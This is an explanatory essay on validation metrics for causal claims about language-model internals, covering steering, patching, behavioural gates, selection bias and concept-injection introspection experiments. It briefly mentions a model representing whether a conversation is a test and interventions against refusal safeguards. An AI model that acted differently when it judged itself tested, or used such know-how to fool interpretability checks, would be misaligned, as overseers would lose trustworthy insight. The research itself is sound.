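# Choosing validation metrics for causal claims about internal model representations

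## What is being claimed and where it can be measured

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Researchers in the field often conclude that a language model represents something internally (the grammatical number of a subject, the truth of a statement, whether the conversation is a test) and that this representation causes part of what the model then writes. To check such a conclusion, they change the model's internal state in the middle of a run and measure what follows. A validation metric is the measurement they use to decide whether the conclusion passes the check. Choosing one is hard because "the model represents X and acts on it" combines several claims, and an experimenter can measure at several points between the internal state and the finished text.

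### From activations to text

English verbs agree with their subjects: *the man in the park is*, *the men in the park are*. A language model that gets this right must carry the subject's number, singular or plural, forward to the verb's position.

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update and adds it to what is already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of work on model internals, write the step at layer ℓ as

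h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here Attn (attention) moves information between token positions, the MLP (a small network that works on each position separately) transforms it, and h′_ℓ is the running sum after attention adds its output. The vector at one layer and one position is called an *activation*. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the activation at the last position into a raw score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. A sampling procedure draws a token from those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the computation runs again for the next token. Suppose that after *the man in the park* the logit of *is* exceeds the logit of *are* by 4.6. The ratio of their probabilities is then e^4.6, or about 100 to 1, so if the text continues with one of these two verbs, it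 will almost always be *is*.

A common guess is that the model represents the subject's grammatical number along a direction, a unit vector v such that the projection v·h is high for plural subjects and low for singular ones. Barez and colleagues consider this a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

Researchers have four standard ways of examining such a direction. *Probing* fits a classifier, usually a linear one, to predict singular or plural from activations on sentences whose number is known, then tests it on new sentences. The other three methods change the activations during a run. *Steering* adds a multiple of the direction, giving h + αv, so that a run on *the man in the park* continues from an activation shifted towards the plural. *Activation patching* replaces the activation at *man* in one run with the activation at *men* from another. *Ablation*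 removes part of the activation, for instance its component along v, by subtracting (v·h)v.

Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, carried out an experiment of this kind on BERT, an older model that fills in a masked word instead of continuing a text. They fitted a series of linear probes, each on what the earlier ones had left over, and took the resulting directions b_1 to b_k as a "number subspace". Their intervention was

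h̃ = h − α Σ λ_j b_j

where λ_j is the coordinate of h along b_j. With α = 1 the number coordinates vanish. With α = 2 they change sign, so the vector for a singular subject should now encode a plural one. The two settings predict different results: erasing number should leave about half the verbs correct, while reversing it should drive accuracy towards zero. At layer 8, with the edit at every position and α = 5, BERT's verbs went from 91.7% correct to 84.6% incorrect.

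More recent models behave similarly. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break an activation into a short list of active features. When they removed plural features from plural subject nouns in Pythia-70M, a small language model, it produced singular verbs, and the reverse edit also worked. Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b gave similar results. Features for *singular* had less effect, so they infer that Pythia-70M marks plurals and leaves singulars unmarked. If so, representing number as a single axis from singular to plural is a convenient simplification.

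### Four claims that share one sentence

The claim that "the model represents subject number along v" can mean any of four things: that number is *readable* from the activations, that moving the activations along v gives *control* over the verb, that the model *uses* v when it produces verbs normally, or that "number" is the right *label* for what v carries.

Claims of readability need the least evidence. It is enough that a probe does well on unseen sentences, and clearly better than the same kind of probe trained on random labels. This result doesn't show whether the model uses the information when it chooses a verb form. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) criticizes most earlier work on the topic for only fitting probes, which leaves open whether the model uses the encodings they find. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that some of the features that mark plural nouns in Pythia-70M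 have no effect on the verb when altered.

Showing control requires an intervention and something to compare it with, either the untouched run or a different intervention. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) places this on the middle rung of a ladder taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The bottom rung is association (does A go with B?), the middle is intervention (does changing A change B?), and the top is the counterfactual (for this very input, would changing A have changed B?). Evidence from one rung does not support claims on the rung above. The paper's example is a model refusing a harmful request. A probe that predicts refusal from a layer's activations supports the claim that refusal is decodable from that layer. An intervention that induces refusal supports the claim that intervening at that site changes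 refusal under the conditions tested. It does not support calling the site *the* refusal mechanism, or expecting the result to hold against new attempts to get round the model's safeguards. Counterfactual claims also need a structural model that specifies what stays fixed when the activation changes, which activation patching alone does not provide.

The same paper's case study on steering is relevant to almost every experiment of this type. Adding a vector shifts a model towards refusal or politeness, more strongly as α grows. Joshi and colleagues argue that this identifies a control handle, meaning that the distribution of outputs under the edit h + αv varies with α, but does not establish that the model "has a refusal variable", as researchers conclude. The vector may mix several concepts, other vectors might have the same effect, and the effect may depend on a shortcut that the model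 does not normally use. In the number example, v could contain a component that the final matrix converts directly into a higher logit for *are*. Steering would then produce plural verbs without relying on how the later layers process the subject's number. To show that a handle is an internal causal variable, Joshi and colleagues ask for evidence that the vector keeps working on other kinds of input, that its effect is specific, and ideally that interventions on it combine with the rest of the model's computation as a causal account predicts.

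Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* draws on the philosophy of cognitive science to propose three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry *information* about the property, which a successful probe can show. The system must *use* that information to perform its task. *Misrepresentation* must also be possible, meaning that an activation could, at least in principle, get the property wrong. Control is not a separate criterion, because intervention is a way to test use and misrepresentation.

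Harding's test for Use removes the information about a property from an activation, leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, and checks whether the output gets worse "in an expected way". Suppose the property is grammatical number. Nobody knows how the later layers decode it, so the edit should reduce the information available to every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for those layers, or in practice to several of them. The activation also carries other properties, and probes for those should give nearly the same predictions before and after the edit. After *the man with the children*, the model gives *is* 99% and *are* 1%. If the edit moves this to 50% each, that is evidence that the model uses the number information. A shift to 99% *was* and 1% *were* is not, even if the model performs much worse, because the edit has disturbed tense and left the preference for the singular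 intact.

Hao and Linzen's experiment does fairly well by that standard. Verbs flipped in the predicted direction, and the edit seems to have been selective. Applying it to words other than nouns and verbs had no effect on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The same treatment along a random eight-dimensional subspace multiplied perplexity by 52.8 on average. This is only part of what Harding asks for, because it doesn't show whether the edit disturbed other information carried by the subject noun itself.

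Whether a model uses a representation can also depend on the sentence. In *the author that the teachers admire is happy*, only *author* indicates the number of the subject, and editing that position in the lower layers brought accuracy close to zero. In *the author that admires the teachers is happy*, the verb *admires* also indicates the number, and the same edit had no effect. Joshi and colleagues make the general point in another of their case studies that showing a component is sufficient to change an output does not show that it is necessary, because other pathways may produce the same effect.

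They are less consistent about where "use" belongs on their ladder. In one appendix, they say that intervening on candidate directions would close the gap between information that can be decoded and information the model uses, which makes use an interventional claim. But the codebook for their survey of published claims classifies "the model uses X to do Y" as counterfactual. Harding's version seems more workable for designing a test. A well-controlled intervention supports a claim of use on the inputs tested, but the stronger claim that this is the only route, or a necessary one, needs separate evidence.

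The remaining question is whether v is labelled correctly. A researcher finds v by contrasting two sets of sentences, so v could instead represent anything else that differs between the sets. Joshi and colleagues give the example of honesty and formality, which no analysis can tell apart if they vary together in the data. If every plural subject in the number data ends in *-s* and no singular one does, v may represent that ending rather than plurality. Interventions along v will not reveal this by themselves, because a mislabelled direction can still change the verb's form. New contrasts can reveal it by including words that break the pattern. *Men* and *children* are plural without the *-s*, *bus* is singular with it, and *scissors* takes a plural verb while naming one object.

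Harding's Misrepresentation criterion adds a check on the model's mistakes. Suppose the model continues *the key to the cabinets* with *are*, and a probe reads the subject as plural. If editing the activation towards the true value, singular, restores *is* without changing other properties, then the model's misrepresentation of the subject's number explains the error. Harding does not present the three criteria as necessary and sufficient conditions, and treats the support they give as a matter of degree. Harding also allows that when two properties are hard to separate, it may be indeterminate which of them the activations represent.

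### How often the wording outruns the evidence

Part of the confusion is about wording. Harding points out that machine learning researchers may call any internal state a "representation", but an explanation such as "it failed because it represented the word as a verb" needs the stricter sense. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals, Joshi and colleagues compared the causal rung each claim's method could support with the rung its wording suggested. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% could be read as making a stronger causal claim than the method supports (95% confidence interval roughly 44% to 63%). Most of these were one rung too high, typically a patching result described as "the circuit" for a task. Two rungs too high were 12.4% of the scored claims, typically probe results described with "encodes". Abstracts were no worse than the body of the papers.

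The figure should be read with caution. Language models did the annotation under human oversight, and agreement among seven of them about which rung a claim's wording belonged to was moderate (Krippendorff's α of 0.56, below the study's preset threshold of 0.6). Joshi and colleagues counted hedged phrases such as "may encode" at full strength, and they counted "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, although many researchers use it loosely to mean "is decodable from". When they excluded the cases that rested only on such conventions, the rate fell to 47.0%. They warn against citing the result as a sign that the underlying findings are unreliable, which it could not show because nobody reran the experiments. The result does support checking a paper's method section to see which of the four claims its experiment tested, because the verb in the abstract is a poor guide.

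### Three levels of measurement

Researchers can take measurements at three points between an intervention and its consequences. Suppose the intervention steers the activation at *man* towards the plural.

A researcher can measure the edit's effect in three places. The first is the activations, where the test is whether a separately trained probe, applied to a later layer, now classifies the subject as plural. This test does not involve the verb. The second is the model's output at the verb's position, where the researcher can compare the log-probabilities of *is* and *are* with and without the edit. One run of each kind gives exact values, with no sampling. The third is generated behaviour. The model writes continuations, many of them if sampling is random, and a person or a program counts how many have a plural verb.

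The probe's output and the generated verbs can disagree. The probe may classify every sentence as plural while the probability of *is* falls only from 99% to 70%, so most of the generated sentences still have a singular verb. In other cases the verbs change but the probe's output does not, as one would expect if the steering vector affected the logits by some other route or if the probe were reading from the wrong place in the model.

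It is often unclear at which level a study measured "behaviour". Hao and Linzen report conjugation accuracy, which they calculated from probabilities rather than by counting written verbs. They scored BERT's answer as singular whenever *is* had a higher probability than *are*. Solinsky and Pakhomov also use the probabilities of singular and plural verbs, so both studies measure behaviour at the level of log-probabilities. For a single verb, this is close to measuring generated text. The gap is larger when the behaviour of interest is a refusal or a deception that takes paragraphs to unfold, and Barez and colleagues note that most methods for tracing a model's computation still explain one specific token at a time.

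Readability claims concern only activations, control claims concern outputs, and use claims connect the two. A test of use therefore needs to establish both what the intervention changed inside the model and how its output changed. Such a test tends to produce several numbers, and the researcher has to decide what each is for before running the experiment. The *primary metric* is the single measure on which the verdict depends. A *secondary metric* qualifies or explains that verdict but cannot replace it. A *gate* is a metric with a threshold that a result must meet before the researcher accepts the claim or interprets the next test.

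A study of grammatical number might first require steering to change the probe's reading from singular to plural in nine out of ten sentences (a gate). It might then use the shift in log-probability between *is* and *are* as its primary metric, and report generated sentences and perplexity on unrelated words as secondary metrics. Another study might apply the gate to the generated sentences and read the probe only if enough verbs had changed. The two designs can lead to opposite conclusions from the same data. The second also risks assuming the causal link under test, because it requires a change in behaviour to pass the gate.

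## How a behavioural gate can assume the claim it should test

Suppose a researcher steers the activation at *man* towards the plural and the model still writes *is*. The claim that the model uses that direction to choose a verb may be false, or the vector may have failed to change the represented number, in which case the run has no bearing on the claim. The second explanation is often correct, because many steering vectors do very little, so it is reasonable to want a rule for discarding failed interventions. But a rule that keeps only the vectors that change the verb assumes the claim is true, because it discards every result that could count against it.

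### Two routes from the edit to the output

A causal diagram, in which an arrow from A to B means that changing A changes B, makes the problem visible. The researcher hopes that the experiment works like this:

intervention → representation → behaviour

The arrow on the left concerns the quality of the tool: does this vector change the represented number? The arrow on the right is the claim under test. But there may also be a bypass path:

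intervention → something else → behaviour

In the number example, the "something else" could be a direct increase in the logit of *are* or general damage to the model. A large enough edit may leave the two verbs about equally likely, so the model produces *are* half the time.

Either route could therefore have changed the verb. If the verb does not change, that suggests one of the arrows in the intended route is missing. The researcher has to measure the representation separately from the verb to find out which.

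A result counts clearly against the claim only if the intervention changed the representation and the behaviour stayed the same. If researchers treat an intervention as valid only when behaviour changes, they discard every such result as a failed intervention. All the remaining interventions changed behaviour, whether or not they did so through the representation, so the claim cannot fail the test.

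### A hundred interventions under two gates

A hypothetical example shows how much information this rule discards. A researcher has 100 candidate interventions that vary in layer, direction and strength, and 40 of them move the representation. If the claim is false, behaviour changes only through bypass paths, which affect 5% of the interventions (5). If the claim is true, 75% of the 40 working interventions change behaviour (30), and bypass paths add 5% of the other 60 (3).

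The researcher can gate these interventions on behaviour, or on a validation probe that never uses the output. (The numbers assume that the probe makes no mistakes.)

| | Claim false | Claim true |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a behavioural gate | 5 | 33 |
| Of these, change behaviour | 5 (100%) | 33 (100%) |
| Pass a gate on an independent probe | 40 | 40 |
| Of these, change behaviour | 2 (5%) | 30 (75%) |

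Whether or not the causal claim is true, a researcher who uses the behavioural gate can truthfully report that every validated intervention changed the model's behaviour. If the claim is false, all 5 interventions that passed the gate changed behaviour by bypassing the representation, and 3 of them did not change the representation at all.

Likelihoods lead to the same conclusion. If an intervention passes the probe gate, a change in behaviour is 15 times as probable when the claim is true as when it is false (0.75 against 0.05), and no change is 3.8 times as probable when the claim is false (0.95 against 0.25). If an intervention passes the behavioural gate, the probability that it changed behaviour is 1 whether the claim is true or false, so the change is not evidence either way.

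The number of survivors, 33 out of 100 rather than 5, can distinguish a true claim from a false one only if the researcher reports all 100 candidates and knows how common bypass effects are. If the claim is false but bypass paths affect 33% of interventions instead of 5%, 33 candidates still pass the behavioural gate. The probe can separate the two cases. When the claim is false, bypass effects would be about equally common among interventions that moved the representation (13 of 40) and those that did not (20 of 60). When it is true, behaviour changes in 30 of 40 and 3 of 60. It is therefore useful to run the behavioural test on interventions that fail the probe gate as well.

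Published studies seldom state a behavioural gate so baldly, but Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, come close. They worked with models that answer questions about images, and extracted a vector for each of six colours. To make a model describe a red flower as blue, they removed each activation's component along "red" and put the same amount back along "blue":

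h′ = h − (h·v_red) v_red + (h·v_red) v_blue

Savietto and colleagues then used the success rate of such swaps as an indicator that the vectors were "functionally relevant internal directions", and compared ways of extracting vectors on that basis. The inference is sound if "functionally relevant" means only that the vectors control the colour word. But they also describe the intervention as changing what the model perceives. The success rate is weaker evidence for that claim, because a vector that merely promoted the word *blue* would score just as well.

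### Choosing the intervention by its result

Tuning an intervention can introduce the same circularity. Researchers don't know in advance which layer, direction and strength will work well, so they try many combinations and keep the best. If they choose it using the same behaviour they later report, the search will favour settings that scored well by chance and settings that act through bypass paths, two problems that need different remedies.

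Chance alone can make an intervention look more effective than it is. Suppose an intervention changes the answer on 5% of trials at every layer and strength, and a researcher tests all 40 combinations of eight layers and five strengths, with 50 trials each. If the results are independent, there is a 79% chance that at least one combination will reach 12% or more. A researcher who reports that combination will report more than twice the true rate.

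Neuroscientists call this *double dipping*, using the same data to choose what to analyse and then to analyse it. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, demonstrated it with brain scans of people doing one of two judgement tasks while looking at pictures of objects. They used all the scanning runs to pick out the voxels, small cubes of brain tissue, that responded differently between any two conditions. Then they trained a classifier on the odd runs and tested it on the even ones, which had already been used to select the voxels. The classifier identified both the object's category and the viewer's task with over 90% accuracy.

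The classifier did equally well when the researchers replaced the scans with random numbers. They had used the test runs when choosing voxels, which favoured voxels whose noise happened to agree across the two halves of the data. When they chose the voxels from independent data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, so that apparent finding was an artefact. Accuracy for the category dropped to about 75% but remained significant, so that effect was real but had been exaggerated.

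Selecting data with a valid test can still bias a later test on the same data. In a simulation, Kriegeskorte and colleagues created a brain region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in condition D. They located it by comparing A with D, using a properly corrected test, and then compared A with B inside it. The difference was significant at the 0.05 level in 20 of 100 simulations, when about 5 would be expected. Of 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008, 57 contained at least one analysis that depended on the selection in this way. Kriegeskorte and colleagues call circularity "the error that beautifies results" and note that it makes a paper easier to publish. They do not conclude that the main claims of the 57 papers are wrong, since some did not rest on the distorted result and some distortions may be small.

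Their main remedy is to select on one set of data and test on another. This guards against chance results but not against bypass paths. A vector that raises the logit of *are* on the calibration sentences will raise it on the test sentences too, and the 5 bypass interventions in the worked example would pass again on fresh prompts. Held-out data can show that an effect is real and repeatable, but checking how the effect arises requires a different test.

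The choice of direction can also assume the result, in a way that is harder to notice. A researcher might average the activations from sentences on which the model wrote *are*, subtract the average from those on which it wrote *is*, and call the difference a plural direction. That difference will include the model's decision to write *are*, so steering along it may change the verb even if the subject's number plays no part. Sorting the sentences by the true number of the subject is better, but it produces almost the same groups if the model is nearly always right. Agreement errors help because the subject and verb differ in number, as in *the key to the cabinets are*, where the subject is singular and the verb plural.

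Sorting by a measured outcome also creates patterns out of noise. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the example of neurons whose average firing rate does not change after a manipulation. When researchers split the neurons by their earlier activity, the quiet ones become more active after the manipulation. Some of them were quiet only by chance at the first measurement, so their activity would have risen without the manipulation. The same effect will appear in prompts sorted by how often a model refused them, on a few samples each.

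The problem is most severe when an intervention is trained on the same score used to validate it. Gradient descent can adjust a vector until the logit of *are* is as high as possible, so a change in the verb is expected. Success on new sentences shows that the vector reliably controls the verb. But because the training rewarded plural verbs however they were produced, success gives little reason to think that the vector works through the model's representation of the subject's number. A random vector is too weak a baseline because it was not optimised. A fairer baseline is a vector trained equally hard for the same output at a position where the claim implies there is no information about the subject, such as a word before it.

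### Selecting on what happens after the intervention

Political scientists have studied a related error, *post-treatment bias*, which affects gates on probes as well as gates on behaviour. It arises when experimenters select or adjust cases using something measured after the treatment. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, imagine a randomly assigned civics class meant to raise voter turnout. A researcher compares only students who show low political interest afterwards. Among students who did not take the class, this group includes many whose interest the class would have raised. Among those who took it, such students have moved into the high-interest group, leaving mainly students from the poorest backgrounds, who are least likely to vote anyway. The class can then appear to reduce turnout even though it does not.

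For the simplest linear model, their result amounts to

measured difference = true effect + γ × (imbalance in u)

where u is some unmeasured trait, here socioeconomic status, and γ is its effect on turnout. Random assignment makes the imbalance zero on average, and selection on a post-treatment variable brings it back. The bias can have any size and either sign. Montgomery and colleagues found selection or adjustment of this kind in 35 of 75 experimental studies from three leading journals. Nine of the 75 used a variable that the article's own analysis showed the treatment to affect.

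A behavioural gate is an extreme case because it selects cases by the outcome itself. But Montgomery and colleagues also criticise dropping participants who fail a manipulation check, and a probe reading taken after an intervention is a manipulation check. If a researcher discards every sentence on which the reading did not flip, only the sentences that were easiest to shift remain. The problem is less severe with a language model because an experimenter can run the same sentence with and without the edit, so every retained sentence has its own control. The result still applies only to sentences like the retained ones. It seems safer to apply the probe gate to the intervention as a whole, using its average effect on calibration sentences, and then count every test sentence regardless of its probe reading.

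### Concept injection and causal bypassing

The dispute over whether language models can introspect shows how hard it is to exclude a bypass path. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models can report on their own activations. To get a concept vector for each of 50 words, Lindsey recorded the activation at the end of a prompt such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for other words. In a new prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into it, and asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. Lindsey added the vector to the model's activations while it processed the question and wrote its answer.

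At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. An answer counted as a success if it was coherent, claimed to detect something before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. In 100 control trials without an injection, none of the production models claimed to detect anything.

Lindsey requires an introspective report to be *grounded*, meaning that it causally depends on the state it describes. The injection is meant to establish this dependence. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) raise the objection of *causal bypassing*, which they credit to Morris and Plunkett. An intervention may produce an accurate report without relying on recognition of the altered state. This objection clearly applies when the model names the injected concept. A bread vector makes the word *bread* more probable in almost any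 answer, so a model that says it is thinking about bread may only have been steered towards saying the word.

The standard reply is that detection is different, because a vector for bread has nothing to do with the idea of an injection and so has no obvious direct route to the answer "yes". Macar and colleagues (2026) focus on detection in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* for much the same reason. They find it unsurprising that a model outputs *bread* after a late injection of "bread", whereas the answer to a yes-or-no question has to depend on whether an injection is present.

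Experiments on two large open models suggest that detecting an injection and naming the concept are separate. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, and found no false detections in 80 control trials. When Qwen detected an injection but named a specific wrong concept, it said "apple" in 3,542 of 4,733 cases. They also placed the concept word in the text of the model's earlier turn, which in Qwen raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4. They propose that the models detect that something is unusual without access to what it is, and name the right concept only because steering makes that word likely.

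The reply about detection faces a counter-objection. A bread vector might do more than make *bread* a more likely next word. It might also make the model tend to mention bread later, and models can plan ahead. The model might then say "Yes, I detect an injected thought" because that lets it talk about bread in the next sentence, while "no" would close the subject. The injection would then cause a true report of an injection without the model recognising it.

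To test this, Lindsey changed the end of the prompt to ask a model that detected nothing to "tell me about a concept of your choice". A model with an urge to discuss bread could now answer "no" and discuss it anyway. Opus 4.1 still detected the injection in nine of 50 trials (18%, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 31%). This is evidence against the urge as the main explanation, but the interval is too wide to show whether the urge made a smaller contribution.

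Macar and colleagues used the same variation on Qwen3-235B and Gemma3-27B, and added a prompt that rewarded detection and penalised any mention of a concept. Detection continued at moderate rates without false positives, so a tendency to mention a concept is also unlikely to explain detection in those models.

A cruder bypass is a general push towards "yes". Hahami and colleagues and *Introspection or confusion?* attribute the effect in some smaller models to this push, although Lindsey found no such push in Opus 4.1. Macar and colleagues tested for a linear version of it in Gemma. If detection depended on a single "yes" direction, then for any two concept vectors A and B, injecting A − B and injecting B − A could not both trigger detection. Among pairs of easily detected concepts, both did 23.3% of the time. A single direction therefore cannot be the whole explanation, but more complicated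 bypass paths remain possible.

Even if the model's report does depend on the altered state, it is still uncertain what the model has recognised. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that in Lindsey's design "my activations were altered" and "my state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. They added trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported these as injections. Even when given a third answer option for manipulation through the text, the models could not reliably distinguish it from injection. Singh and colleagues conclude that general sensitivity to anomalies would explain the results.

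Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) dispute the contrast in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. They argue that under Lindsey's criteria, detecting an internal anomaly counts as introspection if the report is grounded, internal and more than a direct translation of the state into words. This disagreement is partly about how to define introspection, which no choice of gate can settle.

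### Where selection entered these experiments

On most trials, Opus 4.1 did not report the concept that Lindsey had injected. Lindsey considers the possibility that some injections were "below threshold", too weak for the model to notice. Excluding the failed trials on that ground would be a behavioural gate. It would bring the success rate close to 100% and produce a claim that no experiment could contradict. Lindsey counted these trials as failures, and observed that some concepts went unnoticed at strengths that were sufficient for others.

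Lindsey, however, chose the layer and strength by sweeping for the values that scored best on the same measure of success, so the 20% is probably somewhat too high as an estimate for fresh trials. Macar and colleagues likewise fixed the layer and strength for Gemma at the values with the highest rate of correct detection and naming. Singh and colleagues searched for the setting at which each model detected injections most accurately, but then reran it on new samples, which removes much of the effect of chance.

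Lederman and Mahowald calculated detection rates after excluding garbled and off-topic answers. Injection causes many of these answers, so excluding them selects on a post-treatment variable. They allowed settings at which as few as 5% of answers were coherent. At 5%, a detection rate of 30% would mean success on 1.5% of all trials. They also kept only strengths whose peak detection rate reached 25%, which makes the detection rates they report for Llama hard to interpret as typical. Neither choice explains much about why Qwen's wrong guesses were so often "apple".

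Zou and colleagues went furthest in separating selection from testing. They showed each model ten labelled words and asked it to name the one at which they had injected a concept, or to answer "none". They chose the injection layer and strength on calibration words, then tested on words they had not used for that choice. Average accuracy across three models was between 44% and 66%, against 10% for guessing. However, they kept only the 300 concepts with the highest calibration accuracy. As they acknowledge, the figures therefore describe concepts that had already passed a behavioural screen. The figures do not estimate how well the models would do on concepts in general.

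An intervention trained on the output can still support some conclusions about a model's internal representations. Macar and colleagues trained a single vector to improve detection of injected concepts. It raised the detection rate by 75 percentage points on held-out concepts with little change in false positives. Because the vector is the same on every trial, it cannot carry information about whether an injection took place, so the model's activations must already have contained that information. This supports their view that the ability is partly latent, but it is not evidence that the model was using the information when it answered without the vector.

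### Metrics offered in place of assumptions

The absence of a bypass path is an *identification assumption*, a condition that must hold for the data to support the causal conclusion. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions*, argue that papers on model internals often report a validation metric where they should state such an assumption. For instance, a large effect from activation patching does not show whether it travelled through the proposed pathway or a parallel one.

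Lin and Liu audited ten papers across four types of method. None had a section on identification assumptions, six discussed them in part, and four did not state any. Five papers treated a validation metric as causal support outright. Three added caveats but did not separate the metric from identification. The two that clearly separated them were critiques of existing methods. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, and one person did all the coding, so these counts do not estimate how common the practice is.

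In a second audit, two coders assessed 30 papers. They found the substitution in 19 or 26 of them, depending on the rule for settling disagreements. Their agreement on this was moderate (Cohen's κ of 0.43, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). They found no section on assumptions in any paper, but this is limited evidence because they had only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, and an abstract would rarely reveal such a section.

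Still, none of the ten papers has such a section, which suggests that readers should look for the assumption themselves. Lin and Liu want authors to list each core assumption and either test it, show how the conclusion depends on it, or name a finding that would count against it. For a steering experiment, such a finding would be that behaviour changes just as often when the probe reading stays the same as when it changes.

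### When behaviour may act as the gate

A behavioural gate is legitimate if the claim is only about control. A company that wants shorter answers from its model can try hundreds of vectors, keep the one that shortens answers most, and confirm the effect on new prompts. The company claims only that this vector shortens answers, so it doesn't matter whether the vector works through a bypass path. Singh and colleagues make the same distinction about an experiment in which injecting a vector for a named entity changed a model's reports about its own beliefs. The result establishes that the representation has causal effects, but not that the model has introspective access to it.

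A behavioural gate can work for a claim about use if it relies on a different behaviour and different data from the test. A researcher could screen number vectors by whether they change *is* to *are* in one set of sentences, then test the vectors that pass on *himself* and *themselves* in another set. A vector that only raised the logit of *are* would pass the screen but fail the test. A vector that favoured every plural word would pass both, so the two behaviours should depend on the same representation and have as little else in common as possible.

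Savietto and colleagues use part of such a design. After validating their colour vectors by steering, they compared the similarity between vectors with errors in visual search and in judging colour similarity. Successful steering did not guarantee that vector similarity would be related to these errors. They found a correlation, but it cannot replace an intervention on those tasks.

Screening inputs on the untouched model limits the inputs to which the result applies, but it cannot favour interventions that happen to work, because none has been made yet. It is sensible, for example, to keep only sentences on which the model conjugates verbs correctly before any edit. Zou and colleagues similarly chose groups of words among which the model showed no strong preference when nothing was injected.

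Preregistering a behavioural gate prevents researchers from adjusting it later but does not remove the circularity. To judge a published study that used such a gate, readers need to know how many interventions it rejected and how often control vectors of the same size passed after going through the same search. If 33 of 100 candidates passed and 30 of 100 controls did too, the candidates that passed are poor evidence for the claim, however large their effects.

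## Checking that the intended representation changed

The worked example of 100 interventions assumed a perfect validation probe, but real probes make mistakes, and some ways of checking an edit succeed whatever the model does. A psychologist who shows people a sad film before a memory test will ask them how sad they feel, because otherwise a normal memory score could mean that the film didn't make them sad. For a language model, the equivalent is to read the property from the edited activations, using a classifier that wasn't used to produce the edit, before looking at the output.

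### Training the probe

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, developed a procedure for this and tested it on BERT, using sentences such as *the boy with the keys locks the door* in which the model has to fill in the verb. They want to change how BERT represents the grammatical number of the subject, *boy*, without changing how it represents the number of the nearby noun, *keys*, which doesn't affect the correct verb.

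They train the validation probes on 40% of their sentences, use another 40% to train the separate probes that produce the edits, and keep the last 20% for the test. This split avoids validating the edits with the same data used to produce them.

The validation data also need a correction, because the subject's number and the nearby noun's number are correlated in ordinary English. Among the test sentences with a nearby noun, that noun is singular after about 86% of singular subjects and about 71% of plural ones. A probe trained on such sentences can use the nearby noun's number to help predict the subject's, which would make an edit look successful for changing the wrong property. Canby and colleagues therefore discard validation sentences until the two properties are independent. They leave the correlation in the data used to build the edits, because researchers can't always remove it there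 and the check should show what harm it does.

The probes are tested on unedited activations before they are used on edited ones. At BERT's last layer, they identify the subject's number 99.4% of the time and the nearby noun's number 88.4% of the time. The probes are never trained on edited activations. A probe that had seen edited examples labelled "plural" could learn to recognise the edit instead of the plural.

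Training the probe on labels taken from the sentence is an approximation, because the probe should reveal what the model encodes even when the model is wrong about the sentence. This matters little for a property that the model nearly always gets right, but it matters more for something like a model's belief about its situation, for which nobody has true labels.

### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

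A validation probe gives a probability for each value of a property. Canby and colleagues compare these distributions using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

δ(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(z) − Q(z)|

*Completeness* is how close the edited reading comes to the goal. For an edit meant to reverse the property, the goal P* puts probability 1 on the new value, and

completeness = 1 − δ(P_after, P*)

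For an edit meant to remove a property with k possible values, the goal is an even split, and a factor stretches the scale so that it still runs from 0 to 1:

completeness = 1 − (k / (k − 1)) · δ(P_after, even split)

*Selectivity* compares the readings of an untargeted property with and without the edit:

selectivity = 1 − δ(P_after, P_before) / m

Here m is the furthest the reading could have moved from where it started, which is the larger of 1 − min(P_before) and max(P_before). With several untargeted properties, selectivity is the average over them. *Reliability* is the harmonic mean of the two scores:

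reliability = 2 · completeness · selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

Suppose an edit is meant to make a singular subject plural, and the probe afterwards gives plural a probability of 0.9. The distance from the goal is 0.1, so completeness is 0.9. The probe's reading for the nearby noun moves from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.5, 0.5), a distance of 0.3 out of a possible 0.8, so selectivity is 1 − 0.3/0.8 = 0.625. Reliability is 2 × 0.9 × 0.625 / 1.525, or about 0.74.

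The same reading can score very differently depending on the purpose of the edit. If the researcher had been trying to erase grammatical number, a probability of 0.9 for plural would be 0.4 away from an even split, and completeness would be only 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2.

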